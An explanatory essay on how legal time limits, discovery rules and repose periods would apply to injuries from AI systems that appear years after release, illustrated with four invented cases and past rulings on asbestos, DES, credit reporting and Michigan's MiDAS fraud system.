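# Legal time limits for AI harms that appear years after deployment

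## Delayed AI harms and how legal time limits work

Almost every legal system gives an injured person a fixed time to sue and rejects later claims. This seldom causes trouble after a car crash, because the victim knows the same day what happened and usually who did it. But slow-acting products such as asbestos and some prescription drugs made people ill years or decades after exposure, and by then many had lost the right to sue. Some time limits run out before any injury occurs.

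An AI system such as a chatbot or a medical planning model, or a piece of machine-written code, may do damage that comes to light ten or fifteen years after its release. No court has yet decided how legal time limits apply to an AI injury of that age, because the systems are too new. For now, the answer has to come from rules that courts and legislatures made for older hazards.

### Civil claims and the two main routes to compensation

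In a civil claim, one person (the claimant, or plaintiff in the United States) asks a court to order another (the defendant) to right a wrong, normally by paying money. Most injury claims fall under tort law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes as the rules for remedying harm caused by wrongful conduct. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, so time limits vary by state.

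To win a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Under strict product liability, a commercial seller is liable if its product was defective when sold and the defect injured someone, however careful the seller was. Courts are only starting to consider whether software counts as a product for this purpose, as Geistfeld (2025) notes in *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*.

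Both routes work best for bodily injury and damaged property. Courts are more reluctant to hear negligence claims over purely financial loss, so someone whom a bank wrongly turns down for a loan will often need to sue under a specific statute, which may have its own time limit.

### The two clocks

Ireland's Law Reform Commission, in *Limitation of Actions* (2011), uses a traffic accident to show how a time limit works. Under the Irish statute, the injured person has two years to sue, and time stops running when they start the case. If they start it two years and one day after the accident, the defendant can raise the delay as a defence, and if the dates are right, the court must dismiss the claim, whatever its merits. Lawyers call such a claim statute-barred.

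Legislatures accept that result for several reasons. Memories fade and witnesses die, so a late trial is more likely to reach the wrong answer, as the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Clock Start Ticking* (2020) explains. A cut-off also gives a firm, its lenders and its workers some certainty about when old business can no longer produce new debts. *The Puzzling Purposes of Statutes of Limitation* (Ochoa and Wistrich, 1997) says that insurers charge very high rates for liabilities with a long "tail" because they cannot predict how many claims will arrive or how much inflation will raise their cost.

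The two-year Irish limit is a limitation period, which is the time a person has to sue, counted from the injury or from its discovery. The period normally starts at accrual, when the legal claim comes into being. For personal injury, that was traditionally the moment of injury, even if the victim did not know about it. Many legislatures have since added a discovery rule, under which the period starts only when the claimant knew, or reasonably should have known, certain facts. *It's About Time* (Eggen, 2017) quotes New Hampshire's statute as typical. The statute gives claimants three years from when they discovered, or with reasonable diligence should have discovered, both the injury and its causal link to what the defendant did. A limitation period can also pause, which is known as tolling, for example while the claimant is a child.

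A repose period is an outer limit counted from something the defendant did, such as the first sale of the product, regardless of when the injury happened or when anyone discovered it. British lawyers call it a long-stop, and in EU law it is an expiry period. Tolling generally does not pause it, even if the claimant could not have sued earlier. Where a legislature has enacted both a limitation period and a repose period, a claim has to satisfy both.

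Eggen illustrates this with an imaginary state that has a three-year limitation period with a discovery rule, and a ten-year repose period that starts at first sale. The version below adds dates.

| Date | Event | Three-year limitation period | Ten-year repose period |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | A firm sells the product | Not started | Starts |
| June 2015 | The buyer feels well | Not started | Ends |
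| May 2023 | Doctors diagnose an illness and trace it to the product | Starts | Ended almost eight years earlier |
| June 2025 | The buyer sues | Eleven months left | Ended ten years earlier |

The buyer sues within the limitations period but after the repose period has ended, so she loses. She could never have won, because she had no illness to sue over during the repose period. Someone who bought the same product on the same day, fell ill in 2012 and sued the next year would have met both limits. Eggen points out that the only difference between two such people may be how fast the disease developed.

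### Latent injury, hidden harm and dormant defect

Years can pass between an act and a lawsuit for different reasons, and a rule that helps with one kind of delay may not help with another.

A latent injury is one whose symptoms appear long after the event that caused it. The standard example is asbestos disease. Another is the harm caused by diethylstilbestrol (DES), a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women from the 1940s to the 1970s to prevent miscarriage. Some of their children developed cancers and reproductive injuries that typically appeared only years after birth or in adulthood, long after the ordinary time to sue had passed. The main American response to such cases was the discovery rule, which delays the start of the limitation period until the patient could reasonably have discovered the injury but does not change any repose period.

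With a hidden harm, the damage is complete at once but the victim does not know about it. *Rotkiske v. Klemm*, a 2019 US Supreme Court case, shows how such a victim can run out of time to sue. According to the Congressional Research Service, a debt collector sued a consumer in 2009, allegedly delivered the papers to the wrong person, and won by default. The consumer said that he learned of the judgment only in 2014. He sued in 2015 under a federal debt collection statute that allowed one year "from the date on which the violation occurs". The Court applied those words as written and dismissed his case. He lost under the limitation period, not a repose period, because Congress had started the one-year limit at the violation and had not included a discovery rule.

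A dormant defect is a fault present from the start that injures someone only years later, such as a bad weld in a machine guard that eventually fails. A discovery rule usually makes no difference in these cases because the victim knows about the injury immediately. The limitation period starts that day and leaves the usual time to sue. But the repose period could bar the claim because it has been running since the sale.

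Estimates of how common such late injuries are conflict. Ochoa and Wistrich cite an estimate that more than ten years separated the sale from the injury in about ten per cent of reported product cases. An insurance-industry survey of closed claims from 1976 found that the product had been bought more than six years before the accident in only 2.7 per cent of cases. Since every ten-year gap is also a six-year gap, the two figures cannot both describe the same population of claims. Perhaps they show only that late injuries are a minority of product cases, and that the size of the minority depends heavily on which claims are counted.

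### Four invented cases

Four hypothetical cases illustrate these problems with specific dates. Each involves a developer, the firm that makes the AI system, and some also involve a separate deployer, the person or firm that puts it to use.

- **Case A.** A developer releases a companion chatbot, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner in conversation, in January 2027. A girl of 11 uses it that year. In 2040, when she is about 24, doctors diagnose a psychiatric illness linked to that use.
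- **Case B.** A developer releases a model for planning radiotherapy in March 2027. In 2028 the model sets too high a dose for a patient, and in 2043 a second cancer appears.
- **Case C.** In 2027 a credit model wrongly refuses an applicant. The applicant hears nothing more about it until 2034, when an audit reveals the error.
- **Case D.** A firm installs AI-written control code in January 2027. In 2039 the code fails and injures a worker.

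Cases A and B are latent injuries, Case C is a hidden harm and Case D is a dormant defect. Eggen's hypothetical ten-year repose period, counted from release or installation, would end in January 2037 for Case A, three years before the diagnosis, and in March 2037 for Case B, six years before the cancer. In Case D it would end two years before the accident, so the worker would already have no product claim when injured. The claim in Case C would survive, since only seven years pass between the refusal and the audit. But under a one-year limit worded like the one in *Rotkiske*, it would expire in 2028, six years before anyone found the mistake.

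All four cases rest on the assumption that the AI system caused the harm. In a real lawsuit the defendant would dispute this, and in some of the cases the evidence for it is weak.

### How far such harms are documented

Modern companion chatbots are too new for anyone to have observed a thirteen-year delay in an injury from one; Character.AI opened to the public only in 2022. The record does contain a number of injuries that appeared quickly. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the first wave of American suits over chatbots, including *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, and notes that legislatures have reacted mainly to alleged harms such as chatbot-induced suicide. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review of press reports, found at least three suicides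 or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed that a chatbot had played a part. It also warns that journalists' accounts of emotional dependence are not validated measurements. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) gives the timing for 36 cases reported in the media, in which the trouble began anywhere from less than 48 hours to some months into use. If those accounts are right, most of the victims or their families would have little difficulty meeting an ordinary two-year limit.

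Evidence on slower effects is scarcer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who kept doing so reported lower well-being and less time with other people in person. This fits the story behind Case A only loosely. Early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. There was an indirect link through continued use, but one standard deviation more early use went with only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations less well-being. Continued use and well-being were also measured in the same follow-up survey, so unhappy people may have been turning to chatbots more. Nearly 63 per cent of the original group dropped out, the heaviest users disproportionately, although the analysis included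 a statistical correction for this. The study also covered only adults and their self-reported well-being, not children or later psychiatric diagnoses.

Experiments are better at showing cause and effect, but they have been short. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) surveys earlier studies that followed people for three, four or twelve weeks. In the four-week study, people who talked longer with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the changes might have happened anyway. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which chatbot use had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after that study ended, word games had proved more habit-forming than the AI companion. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots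 in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025), which pools trials in adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots eased distress overall, though generative ones did so less consistently and their long-term effects remain untested.

The evidence is weaker still for children. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, found mostly one-off surveys, which cannot show whether the chatbot use or the distress came first. One of the few studies to follow teenagers over time, in China, found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The review also reports that about 62.5 per cent of mental disorders emerge before age 25, so the woman in Case A falls ill at an age when many people do for reasons unrelated to chatbots. It is reasonable to worry that a chatbot could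 cause an illness like hers, and researchers have described ways it might happen, but at present it is a hypothesis.

Case B is better supported in one respect. Doctors have long known that radiation can cause a new tumour years or decades after treatment, so an overdose in 2028 could plausibly produce a cancer in 2043. The first step is conjecture: a planning model sets the wrong dose and the clinic does not catch it. Even if that happened today, the resulting cancers might not appear until the 2030s or 2040s.

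The closest documented example of Case C is *Rotkiske*, where the hidden harm came from a lawsuit and no algorithm was involved. A rejected applicant has little reason to suspect the model behind the decision, and without an audit the error may never be recorded. The shortage of known cases is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

As for Case D, Ramakrishnan writes that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current chatbots, are already used as programmers but are still unreliable in many respects. The article also cites Anthropic's report that one of its models had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, some in every major operating system and web browser. Those flaws remained in finished, heavily used software until a better tool found them, much as Case D assumes. But people wrote much of that software, so the finding does not show that hidden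 faults are more common in AI-written code or stay hidden longer. The comparison is also limited because a security flaw does its damage when an attacker exploits it, whereas a fault in control code can hurt someone without an attacker. Better tools might shorten the wait in Case D, if the firm checks its old code with a newer model before 2039.

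## When the clock starts: discovering an injury and its cause

Cases A and B depend first on when the limitation period starts. The woman in Case A falls ill thirteen years after she used the chatbot, and the patient in Case B develops cancer fifteen years after the overdose. If the period starts with the use or the overdose, a limit of two or three years will run out before either has an injury to sue for, even if it pauses during the girl's childhood. If it starts when they learn what made them ill, both may be able to sue in time, unless a repose period has already ended the claim.

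### From exposure to discovery

Many American courts long used the earlier date. In New York, the opinions in *Giordano v Market Am., Inc* (Smith, 2010) trace the rule to a 1936 decision, which held that the time limit ran from the moment a harmful substance entered the body. The state's courts followed this rule until the legislature changed the law in 1986.

The best-known early departure is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urie v. Thompson* (1949). Tom Urie had worked for about thirty years as a fireman on steam locomotives, which drop sand on the rails for grip. He alleged that badly adjusted equipment had filled his cab with dust from the sand, which was 80 to 90 per cent silica. In May 1940 he became too ill to work, and within weeks doctors diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. He sued in November 1941 under a federal statute for railway workers with a three-year limit,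 so his claim was in time only if it had accrued after November 1938.

The railroad argued that Urie must have contracted the disease long before then without noticing. The Court also considered a theory that each breath of dust was a separate wrong, which would have limited his claim to the harm from his last eighteen months at work. It rejected both because either would have held Urie responsible for failing to diagnose a disease that had no symptoms yet, and it did not think Congress meant such consequences to follow from "blameless ignorance". His claim accrued in 1940, when the accumulated effects of the dust appeared.

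Urie learned of his disease and its cause at almost the same time, so the U.S. Supreme Court did not need to decide whether the clock starts when someone knows what hurt him or only when he also knows that somebody was at fault. The Court took up that question thirty years later in *United States v. Kubrick* (1979). In April 1968 a Veterans Administration hospital in Pennsylvania treated a veteran named Kubrick for an infected leg by washing the wound with neomycin, an antibiotic. About six weeks after he went home, his ears began to ring and he lost some of his hearing. In January 1969 a specialist told him that neomycin was very possibly the cause. In June 1971 another doctor told him that the hospital should not have used it. Kubrick sued in 1972 under a statute with a two-year time limit.

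The Court held that Kubrick's claim was too late because time had started in January 1969. Justice White reasoned that an injured person may have no way of knowing that he is hurt, and the defendant may control the evidence about the cause. But once the injured person knows what happened and who did it, he can ask other doctors and lawyers whether the treatment was proper. The lower courts had excused Kubrick partly because of the "technical complexity" of the medical question. White replied that negligence is often complicated, and that an exception for complexity would be hard to confine to medical cases.

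Justice Stevens and two colleagues dissented. The trial judge had found that Kubrick made every reasonable effort to learn the truth, while the agency kept telling him that nobody was at fault. The agency also told him that one of his own doctors had suggested a link to his old job as a machinist. Kubrick confronted the doctor, who denied saying so and said the hospital should never have used the drug. Stevens also doubted that doctors readily tell patients about a colleague's mistakes. The dissent seems right about what could be expected of this patient, but the majority's rule is easier to apply because a court only has to determine when the patient learned two facts.

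In California, the time limit starts to run when the claimant suspects wrongdoing. In *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co* (Panelli, 1988), the claimant, Christine Jolly, was born in 1951 to a mother who had taken the drug DES. She learned this in 1972, when a clinic found a precancerous condition, and in 1978 surgeons removed her uterus and part of her vagina because of cancer. She tried to find out whose pills her mother had taken, but the prescribing doctor was dead, the pharmacist had no record of the brand, and hundreds of companies had made DES to the same formula. In 1980 the state's highest court allowed women who could not identify the manufacturer to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. The time limit was one year, and Jolly sued almost a year after that decision.

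Jolly lost because the court held that the period starts when the claimant suspects, or should suspect, that someone has wronged her. She does not need evidence by then, because gathering it is part of what a lawsuit is for. As Justice Panelli put it, "she cannot wait for the facts to find her". Jolly had admitted that by 1978 she thought the drug was defective and wanted to make a claim. Her claim was too late even though she did not know who the manufacturer was. It also did not help her that before 1980 a California appeal court had ruled out claims like hers, since a change in the law does not revive a claim that is already too late. The court conceded that this can be harsh, but feared that every new precedent would otherwise reopen old disputes.

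Unlike the rule in *Kubrick*, California's rule starts the period only once the claimant has reason to suspect wrongdoing as well as a cause. In practice the period can start just as early, because a hunch may be enough.

*Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005), decided by the Supreme Court of California, concerned a patient who sued her surgeon before learning that a surgical stapler might have caused her injury. Brandi Fox had a gastric bypass in April 1999 and became gravely ill when her intestine leaked at a stapled closure. The surgeon's report on the operation to repair the leak gave no cause for it. Fox sued him and the hospitals in June 2000. In August 2001 he testified that he had used an Ethicon stapler and that such staplers had caused leaks before. Fox added the manufacturer to her suit that November, more than two years after the bypass. The limit for filing was then one year.

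The court held that if a reasonable investigation would have pointed only to a surgeon's mistake, the time limit for the product claim does not start until an investigation would have revealed the product's part in the injury. It rejected Ethicon's argument that once a patient has reason to sue anyone over an injury, the time limit starts for claims against every possible defendant. Under Ethicon's rule, patients would have to accuse manufacturers without any evidence and risk penalties for it. The ruling only let Fox amend her complaint, and she still had to prove that she could not have suspected the stapler earlier.

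### What the claimant has to know

The limitation period may not start until a claimant knows, or has reason to know, some or all of four facts: that she is injured, what caused the injury, that the cause involved a defect or other wrongdoing, and who is responsible. A rule that requires more of these facts usually starts the period later. The table shows which facts each of the main rules requires.

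| Rule | Injury | Cause | Defect or wrongdoing | Defendant's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rule (New York before 1986) | No | No | No | No |
| New York, CPLR 214-c | Yes | No, with a narrow exception | No | No |
| Claims against the US government, *Kubrick* | Yes | Yes | No | Not decided |
| California, *Jolly* and *Fox* | Yes | Suspicion is enough | Suspicion is enough | No |
| England and Wales, Limitation Act 1980 | Yes, if significant | Yes | The facts, not their legal meaning | Yes |

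The Limitation Act 1980 requires the claimant to know the most before the clock starts. It gives an injured person three years from the injury or, if later, from the "date of knowledge". That is the date when she first knows that the injury is significant, that it is attributable at least partly to the act or omission she complains of, and who the defendant is. An injury is significant if a reasonable person would have thought it worth suing over, assuming the defendant admitted liability and could pay. In a product liability claim, she must know that the damage is attributable to the facts she says make up the defect. She need not know whether those facts amount in law to negligence or a defect, much as in *Kubrick*. The Act also treats her as knowing whatever she could reasonably have learned with expert help, unless she took all reasonable steps to get that help and the expert failed to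 find the relevant fact. Someone like Jolly, who could not name the manufacturer, would have had a much better argument under this test.

New York's statute, *N.Y. Civil Practice Law & Rules Section 214-C* (CPLR 214-c), requires far less. It gives a person harmed by the latent effects of a substance three years to sue from when she discovered the injury or reasonably should have. The statute does not define discovery of "the injury", but Titone (1997) settled the meaning in *In the Matter of New York County DES Litigation*, better known as *Wetherill v. Eli Lilly*.

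Susan Wetherill's mother had allegedly taken the drug DES. By 1988 doctors had diagnosed Wetherill with serious reproductive abnormalities, and in March of that year her sister told her she believed their mother had taken the drug. Wetherill sued in August 1992, arguing that a person discovers an injury only when she knows that something outside her body caused it. *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (Moulton, 2016) recounts that the court rejected this argument and started the clock at the diagnosis. It reasoned that the legislature had been thinking only of symptoms, and that a test based on causes would depend on how much medicine the patient knew and how good her doctor was.

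The rule can be severe for someone harmed as a child. New York Appellate Digest's *Lead Poisoning, Statute of Limitations Runs From When the Symptoms Are First* (2017) summarises the case of a 28-year-old woman who sued over lead paint. Doctors had first found high levels of lead in 1990, when she was very young. An appeal court dismissed her claim because the time limit ran from when the symptoms were first discovered, whether or not she knew their cause at that point.

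Symptoms also have to be serious enough to start the clock, and courts have no precise test for that. Arlene Feinberg died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, and Moulton had to decide whether she had discovered her illness before February 2008. She had suffered chest pain and fluid around the lungs since 2005, but doctors had blamed other causes, such as pneumonia. She was still working in 2007 and was diagnosed with the cancer in 2010. Moulton left the question to a jury, noting that New York courts look at whether the person sought regular treatment, missed work, had to limit physical activity or filed for workers' compensation.

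A 2023–24 New York bill, *NY A04472*, would have presumed that discovery happens on the day the patient hears the diagnosis. The statute's wording had not changed as of July 2026.

### When a mild illness comes first

Discovery rules create a further problem when one exposure causes several diseases. If a minor illness starts the time limit for every later disease, a person can lose the right to sue over a cancer before it develops.

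Henry Wilson installed insulation around Washington from 1941. In February 1973 an X-ray revealed "mild asbestosis", a scarring of the lungs. In February 1978 doctors diagnosed mesothelioma, and he died that May. His widow sued a year later, under a three-year limit. The manufacturers argued that Wilson had a single claim for all the effects of asbestos, and that it accrued in 1973. *Wilson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* (Ginsburg, 1982) rejected this and held that the time limit for a separate and distinct disease does not start until that disease appears.

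Judge Ginsburg's most persuasive reason concerns damages. American courts generally compensate a future illness only if it is more likely than not to occur. Had Wilson sued in 1973, the manufacturers would have said that his risk of cancer was well below 50 per cent, and he would probably have recovered nothing for it. Yet under their argument, by 1978 it was too late to sue. She added that evidence about a latent disease tends to improve with time, and that the manufacturers' rule would push people with mild symptoms to sue just in case. Her decision left open whether a worker who had already sued over asbestosis could sue again over a cancer.

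Courts in many states followed her, and the Supreme Court of California's *Pooshs v. Philip Morris* (2011) extended the idea to tobacco. Nikki Pooshs smoked from 1953 to 1987. Doctors diagnosed a chronic lung disease in 1989 and gum disease a year or two later, and she knew that smoking had caused both. She sued only after she was diagnosed with lung cancer in 2003. A federal judge had compared her illnesses to a broken arm and a broken leg from one car crash, which a victim must include in a single lawsuit. The state court held that the earlier diseases did not start the time limit for suing over the cancer if the cancer was a separate disease. The court assumed that it was, because settling the question would require medical evidence, and limited the ruling to latent diseases.

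This rule fits Case B well. Suppose the overdose in 2028 burned the patient's skin, and he knew why but did not sue. A burn and a tumour fifteen years later are plainly different conditions, so a court that follows *Wilson* would probably let him sue over the cancer in 2043. Without the rule, his time to sue would have run out around 2030.

In Case A, it is harder to separate one illness from another. The girl might become anxious and sleep badly at 15, then be diagnosed with severe depression at 24. Her lawyers would call the depression a separate illness, while the developer would argue that it was a later stage of the same one. Psychiatric conditions often overlap and change over time, so expert witnesses could easily disagree. If the court accepted the view of the developer's experts, the limitation period could have started in her teens, provided she had reason by then to connect her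 symptoms with the chatbot.

### When someone should suspect an AI system

The patient in Case B at least knows that he had radiotherapy, and in 2043 his doctors may tell him that it probably caused the new cancer. But even correctly planned radiotherapy can cause second cancers, so he could reasonably assume that his cancer was a known side effect of the treatment that saved his life.

Under the reasoning in *Kubrick*, that would not help him. He would know that he was injured and that the treatment had caused it, and he could ask another specialist whether the dose was right. A two-year limit would give him until 2045 to sue. In California, the clock would not start until he had some reason to suspect wrongdoing, and it might start later for his claim against the developer than for his claim against the hospital. Suppose he sues the hospital in 2044, and in 2046 a hospital physicist testifies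 that a planning model set the dose. The model's role would resemble that of the hidden stapler in *Fox*. Under California's current two-year limit, he could add the developer to the suit until 2048 if he could not reasonably have learned of the model's role sooner.

That condition may be hard to meet. The Supreme Court of California requires a claimant to investigate all potential causes of an injury, and clinics keep records of radiotherapy doses. If planning models are routine by 2043, a judge may well think any competent lawyer would have asked about the software at the start.

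The answer could be different under New York law. CPLR 214-c excludes medical malpractice, so he could not use it in a malpractice claim against the hospital. If he sued the developer, a court would have to decide whether a beam of radiation is a "substance".

The woman in Case A would struggle to use the New York statute. It defines exposure as "absorption, contact, ingestion, inhalation, implantation or injection", and Smith wrote that its whole purpose was to deal with exposure to substances. A conversation with a chatbot does not seem to qualify. The state's ordinary three-year limit would probably apply instead, and a court would have to decide whether she was injured when she used the product in 2027 or when she became ill.

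Under a rule like California's, she would have a better chance. Many things could have contributed to her psychiatric illness, so without some further clue, a reasonable person in her position would have no particular reason to suspect software she used at 11. If her doctor first suggests the link in 2040, a two-year limit would give her until 2042. But a stray remark could change this. If she told a therapist at 19 that the chatbot had ruined her life and that the company should pay, the developer would quote her, as Jolly's opponents quoted Jolly.

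### News reports and warnings

Publicity might be one such clue. By 2040 a woman with this illness could probably find years of articles and lawsuits about companion chatbots. In similar disputes over drugs and tobacco, courts have not held that publicity automatically starts the clock for everyone.

In *Jolly*, the court noted that an investigation in 1978 would have turned up many articles about DES and many lawsuits. But Jolly was already ill and suspicious, so she had a reason to look. The New York court in Wetherill's case also referred to "considerable public awareness" of the drug's effects, while recognising that such knowledge spreads unevenly through the population. The diagnosis alone had started the clock, so the court did not need to rely on publicity to decide the case.

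Tobacco companies once won a ruling from a federal appeals court that California law presumes the public to know that smoking is addictive, so a longtime smoker could not claim to have only just found out. The state's highest court later rejected any such special presumption, as the opinion in *Pooshs* explains. Claimants in California are still generally presumed to know the wrongful cause of their injuries, but they can rebut that presumption with specific facts.

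A manufacturer's warning may matter more than newspaper coverage. The Supreme Court of California describes an earlier case, *Norgart v. Upjohn*, in which parents sued after their daughter killed herself with an overdose of drugs including the sedative Halcion. The package insert mentioned a possible risk of suicide, and the parents came across it when they looked into her death. The court held that they had reason to discover their claim soon afterwards. A chatbot company that warned users about dependence or self-harm could argue that its warning also gave people reason to discover a claim, so a warning that protects some users might shorten the time others have to sue.

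The weight of a warning or report would depend on its subject. A woman in 2040 would learn little from an article on the suicides and other rapid harms reported so far about whether childhood use can cause an illness in her twenties. A widely reported study of that question, published in 2036, would be much more relevant. The time limit could not start before she fell ill, but once she did, a court might expect her or her doctors to find the study quickly.

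Claimants also do not get extra time to wait for publicity about a cause. The claimant in *Giordano* had several strokes in March 1999 after taking a supplement containing ephedra, a plant-based stimulant. He said he learned of a possible connection only in February 2003, from news reports about a baseball player's death, and he sued that July. He argued that the time limit should not start running until the science reached non-experts. The court refused to create a "publicity" test and said injured people should seek expert advice instead of waiting for the media.

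### When scientists disagree about the cause

Giordano's case also shows that a deadline can pass before the cause of an injury is established. Studies from 1996 onwards suggested a link between ephedra and strokes, but a federal court found that the evidence still did not establish one with scientific certainty in 2005. The ordinary three-year time limit had expired in March 2002, so he needed the exception in CPLR 214-c.

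Under that exception, someone who discovers the cause of an injury within five years of discovering the injury has one more year to sue. If the ordinary three years are over by then, she must also prove that they ended before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. Smith interpreted "enough" to mean that the relevant experts generally accept the causal link, which is also New York's test for whether an expert may testify about a scientific principle. A first suggestive study therefore does not rule out the extension. The court left it to the federal judges to decide when the ephedra research had met this standard.

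Suppose a state adopted the same rule for AI, and the woman in Case A received her diagnosis in January 2040. Her ordinary period would end in January 2043. If she first learned of the cause from research published in 2044, when experts had only just accepted it, she would have a year from then to sue. If that research appeared in 2048, she would be too late, however careful she had been. The exception would do little for the patient in Case B, because experts have long accepted that radiation can cause cancer and he lacks information about one dose.

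California's rule has no such window. If the woman suspects in 2040 that the chatbot harmed her, her time starts then, even if researchers still disagree about whether that is possible. She would have to sue by 2042 and might lose for lack of evidence, but if she waited for better research, she could lose for suing too late. Jolly faced a similar problem with the law, since before 1980 she would have had to bring a claim that was hopeless under existing precedent.

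### Does opacity defeat the discovery rule?

A claimant could argue that rules made for injuries from drugs and dust cannot work for AI. Every DES patient took much the same drug, so doctors could compare patients and publish what they found. A chatbot has a different conversation with each user, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. By 2040 nobody outside the company may be able to examine the version from 2027, and even the company may be unable to explain why that version gave a particular answer. On this view, the claimant never gets the facts that would make suspicion reasonable. A court would then have to leave the period open indefinitely or pretend that she should have known something she had no way to find out.

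Courts do not require claimants to understand how a product harmed them before the clock starts. Kubrick did not need to know how neomycin damages hearing. Jolly's time ran even though the manufacturers still denied in 1988 that DES was defective. Similarly, the patient in Case B has to suspect the treatment or the planning system, but does not have to know how a neural network calculated the dose. White's answer to the "technical complexity" argument in *Kubrick* applies with little change to a claim about machine learning.

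The reply seems right as a description of the law for most physical injuries, so the difficulty of the technology will not usually give claimants more time. But White also assumed that an injured person could get a useful answer by asking. That assumption holds if an independent specialist can inspect the treatment plan and see that the dose was too high, but not if the only evidence is a deleted model or a log that the developer refuses to release. White gave the defendant's control over such facts as a reason for not starting the clock before the patient knows the cause. Opacity should therefore delay the clock when it hides whether the system caused the injury, but not when it hides only how the system caused it.

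Even then, a claimant who relies on the discovery rule in California has to state when and how she found out, and why she could not have found out earlier despite reasonable diligence. A general complaint about black boxes would not be enough. The patient in Case B might have to show that he asked the hospital for his dose records in 2043 and that they did not mention a planning model. Someone who never learns that an algorithm was involved has a harder problem, because nothing prompts her to ask.

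## Hidden harm from automated decisions

The patient in Case B will eventually have a tumour, which gives him a reason to ask questions. The applicant in Case C has only a refusal from 2027, which may not make him suspicious because lenders often turn people down for good reasons. Yet if the bank or the developer broke the law in scoring him and he lost a loan because of it, his claim may be complete on the day he was refused.

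A person harmed by an automated decision may not realize it. He may not know that software made the decision, or he may know but assume that it was right. A job applicant may not even know there was a decision, if a screening tool ranks her so low that no recruiter opens her file. Discrimination is especially hard to detect from a single case, because proving it usually means comparing how a tool treated thousands of people, and each applicant sees only one result.

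### False fraud findings in Michigan

The closest decided case about an automated system comes from Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, a fraud-detection system called MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, according to Michigan Public (2022). The state's unemployment agency then took money from people's wages and tax refunds. Anyone who sues a Michigan agency over property damage or personal injury has to file a claim, or notice of one, within six months of "the happening of the event giving rise to the cause of action". In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019), a Michigan Supreme Court case, the parties disputed which event started the six months.

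Grant Bauserman received benefits until March 2014. In December 2014 the agency told him he had misled it and owed $19,910. He appealed online the next day and later sent a letter from his former employer confirming that he had not worked there while on benefits. The agency intercepted his tax refunds anyway. Teddy Broe said he missed the accusation because the agency had sent it to an online account he had stopped using after he found work. The third claimant, Karl Williams, had been losing part of his wages since at least May 2014.

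| Claimant | Accusation | First money taken | Accusation withdrawn | Joined the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bauserman | 3 December 2014 | 16 June 2015 | 30 September 2015 | 9 September 2015 |
| Broe | 15 July 2014 | May 2015 | 4 November 2015 | 19 October 2015 |
| Williams | 22 June 2012 | 16 May 2014 at the latest | Not withdrawn when he sued | 19 October 2015 |

The three courts counted the time limit from different dates. The trial court counted from the letters withdrawing the accusations and let the case proceed. The appeal court counted from the original accusations and found that all three men had filed too late. The state's highest court counted from the day the agency first took each man's money, so Bauserman and Broe had filed in time and Williams had filed almost a year late.

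Justice Markman reasoned that the state constitution forbids taking property without a fair procedure, so an unfair procedure violates nobody's rights until the state takes something. The agency replied that the unfair procedure was itself the wrong and the lost money was only its result. It cited a U.S. Supreme Court decision that allowed token damages to students whose schools had suspended them without a hearing, even if the suspensions were justified. Markman answered that the suspended students had already lost schooling.

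His choice of date mattered a great deal because, under the appeal court's rule, Bauserman's six months would have ended on 3 June 2015, thirteen days before the agency took his refunds. Broe's would have ended about four months before he lost anything.

Still, the ruling did not introduce a discovery rule. Under Michigan's *Revised Judicature Act of 1961*, a claim normally accrues when the wrong is done, "regardless of the time when damage results". The Michigan Supreme Court had already held in *Trentadue v. Buckler* that judges may not add a discovery rule to that text. So a person who failed to notice a smaller refund would apparently have had the same six months as everyone else. Michigan's appeal court has relaxed the deadline for some constitutional claims where enforcing it would in effect shut people out of court. Bauserman and the other plaintiffs did not rely on that exception,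 and the justices expressed no view on it.

The deadline excluded many people from the case. The State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement and said that, because of the 2019 ruling, the class could include only people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015, exactly six months before Bauserman sued. Those who lost money earlier had probably had less chance to learn that thousands of others had received the same accusation.

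### Credit reports and equal credit

Unlike Bauserman, who knew that his money was gone, Adelaide Andrews did not know that anything had happened. In 1993 she filled in a form at a doctor's office in California, and the receptionist copied her details, moved to Las Vegas and used them to apply for credit. The credit agency TRW matched the surname, first initial and Social Security number and sent Andrews's file to four companies, on 25 July, 27 September and 28 October 1994 and on 3 January 1995. Three of them turned the impostor down, and the bad marks went on Andrews's record. She found out on 31 May 1995, when she tried to refinance her home, and sued on 21 October 1996.

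At the time, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave people two years to sue "from the date on which the liability arises". In *TRW v. Andrews* (2001, reproduced by FindLaw), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the two years ran from each disclosure. Andrews was therefore too late to sue over the first two disclosures, but met the deadline for the third by a week. Justice Ginsburg wrote the opinion, as she had in the *Wilson* asbestos case when she was an appeal judge. Congress had included a discovery rule only for cases where the defendant had wilfully misrepresented certain facts, and she inferred that it had not wanted one elsewhere. She added that credit reporting was not an area that "cries out for application of a discovery rule".

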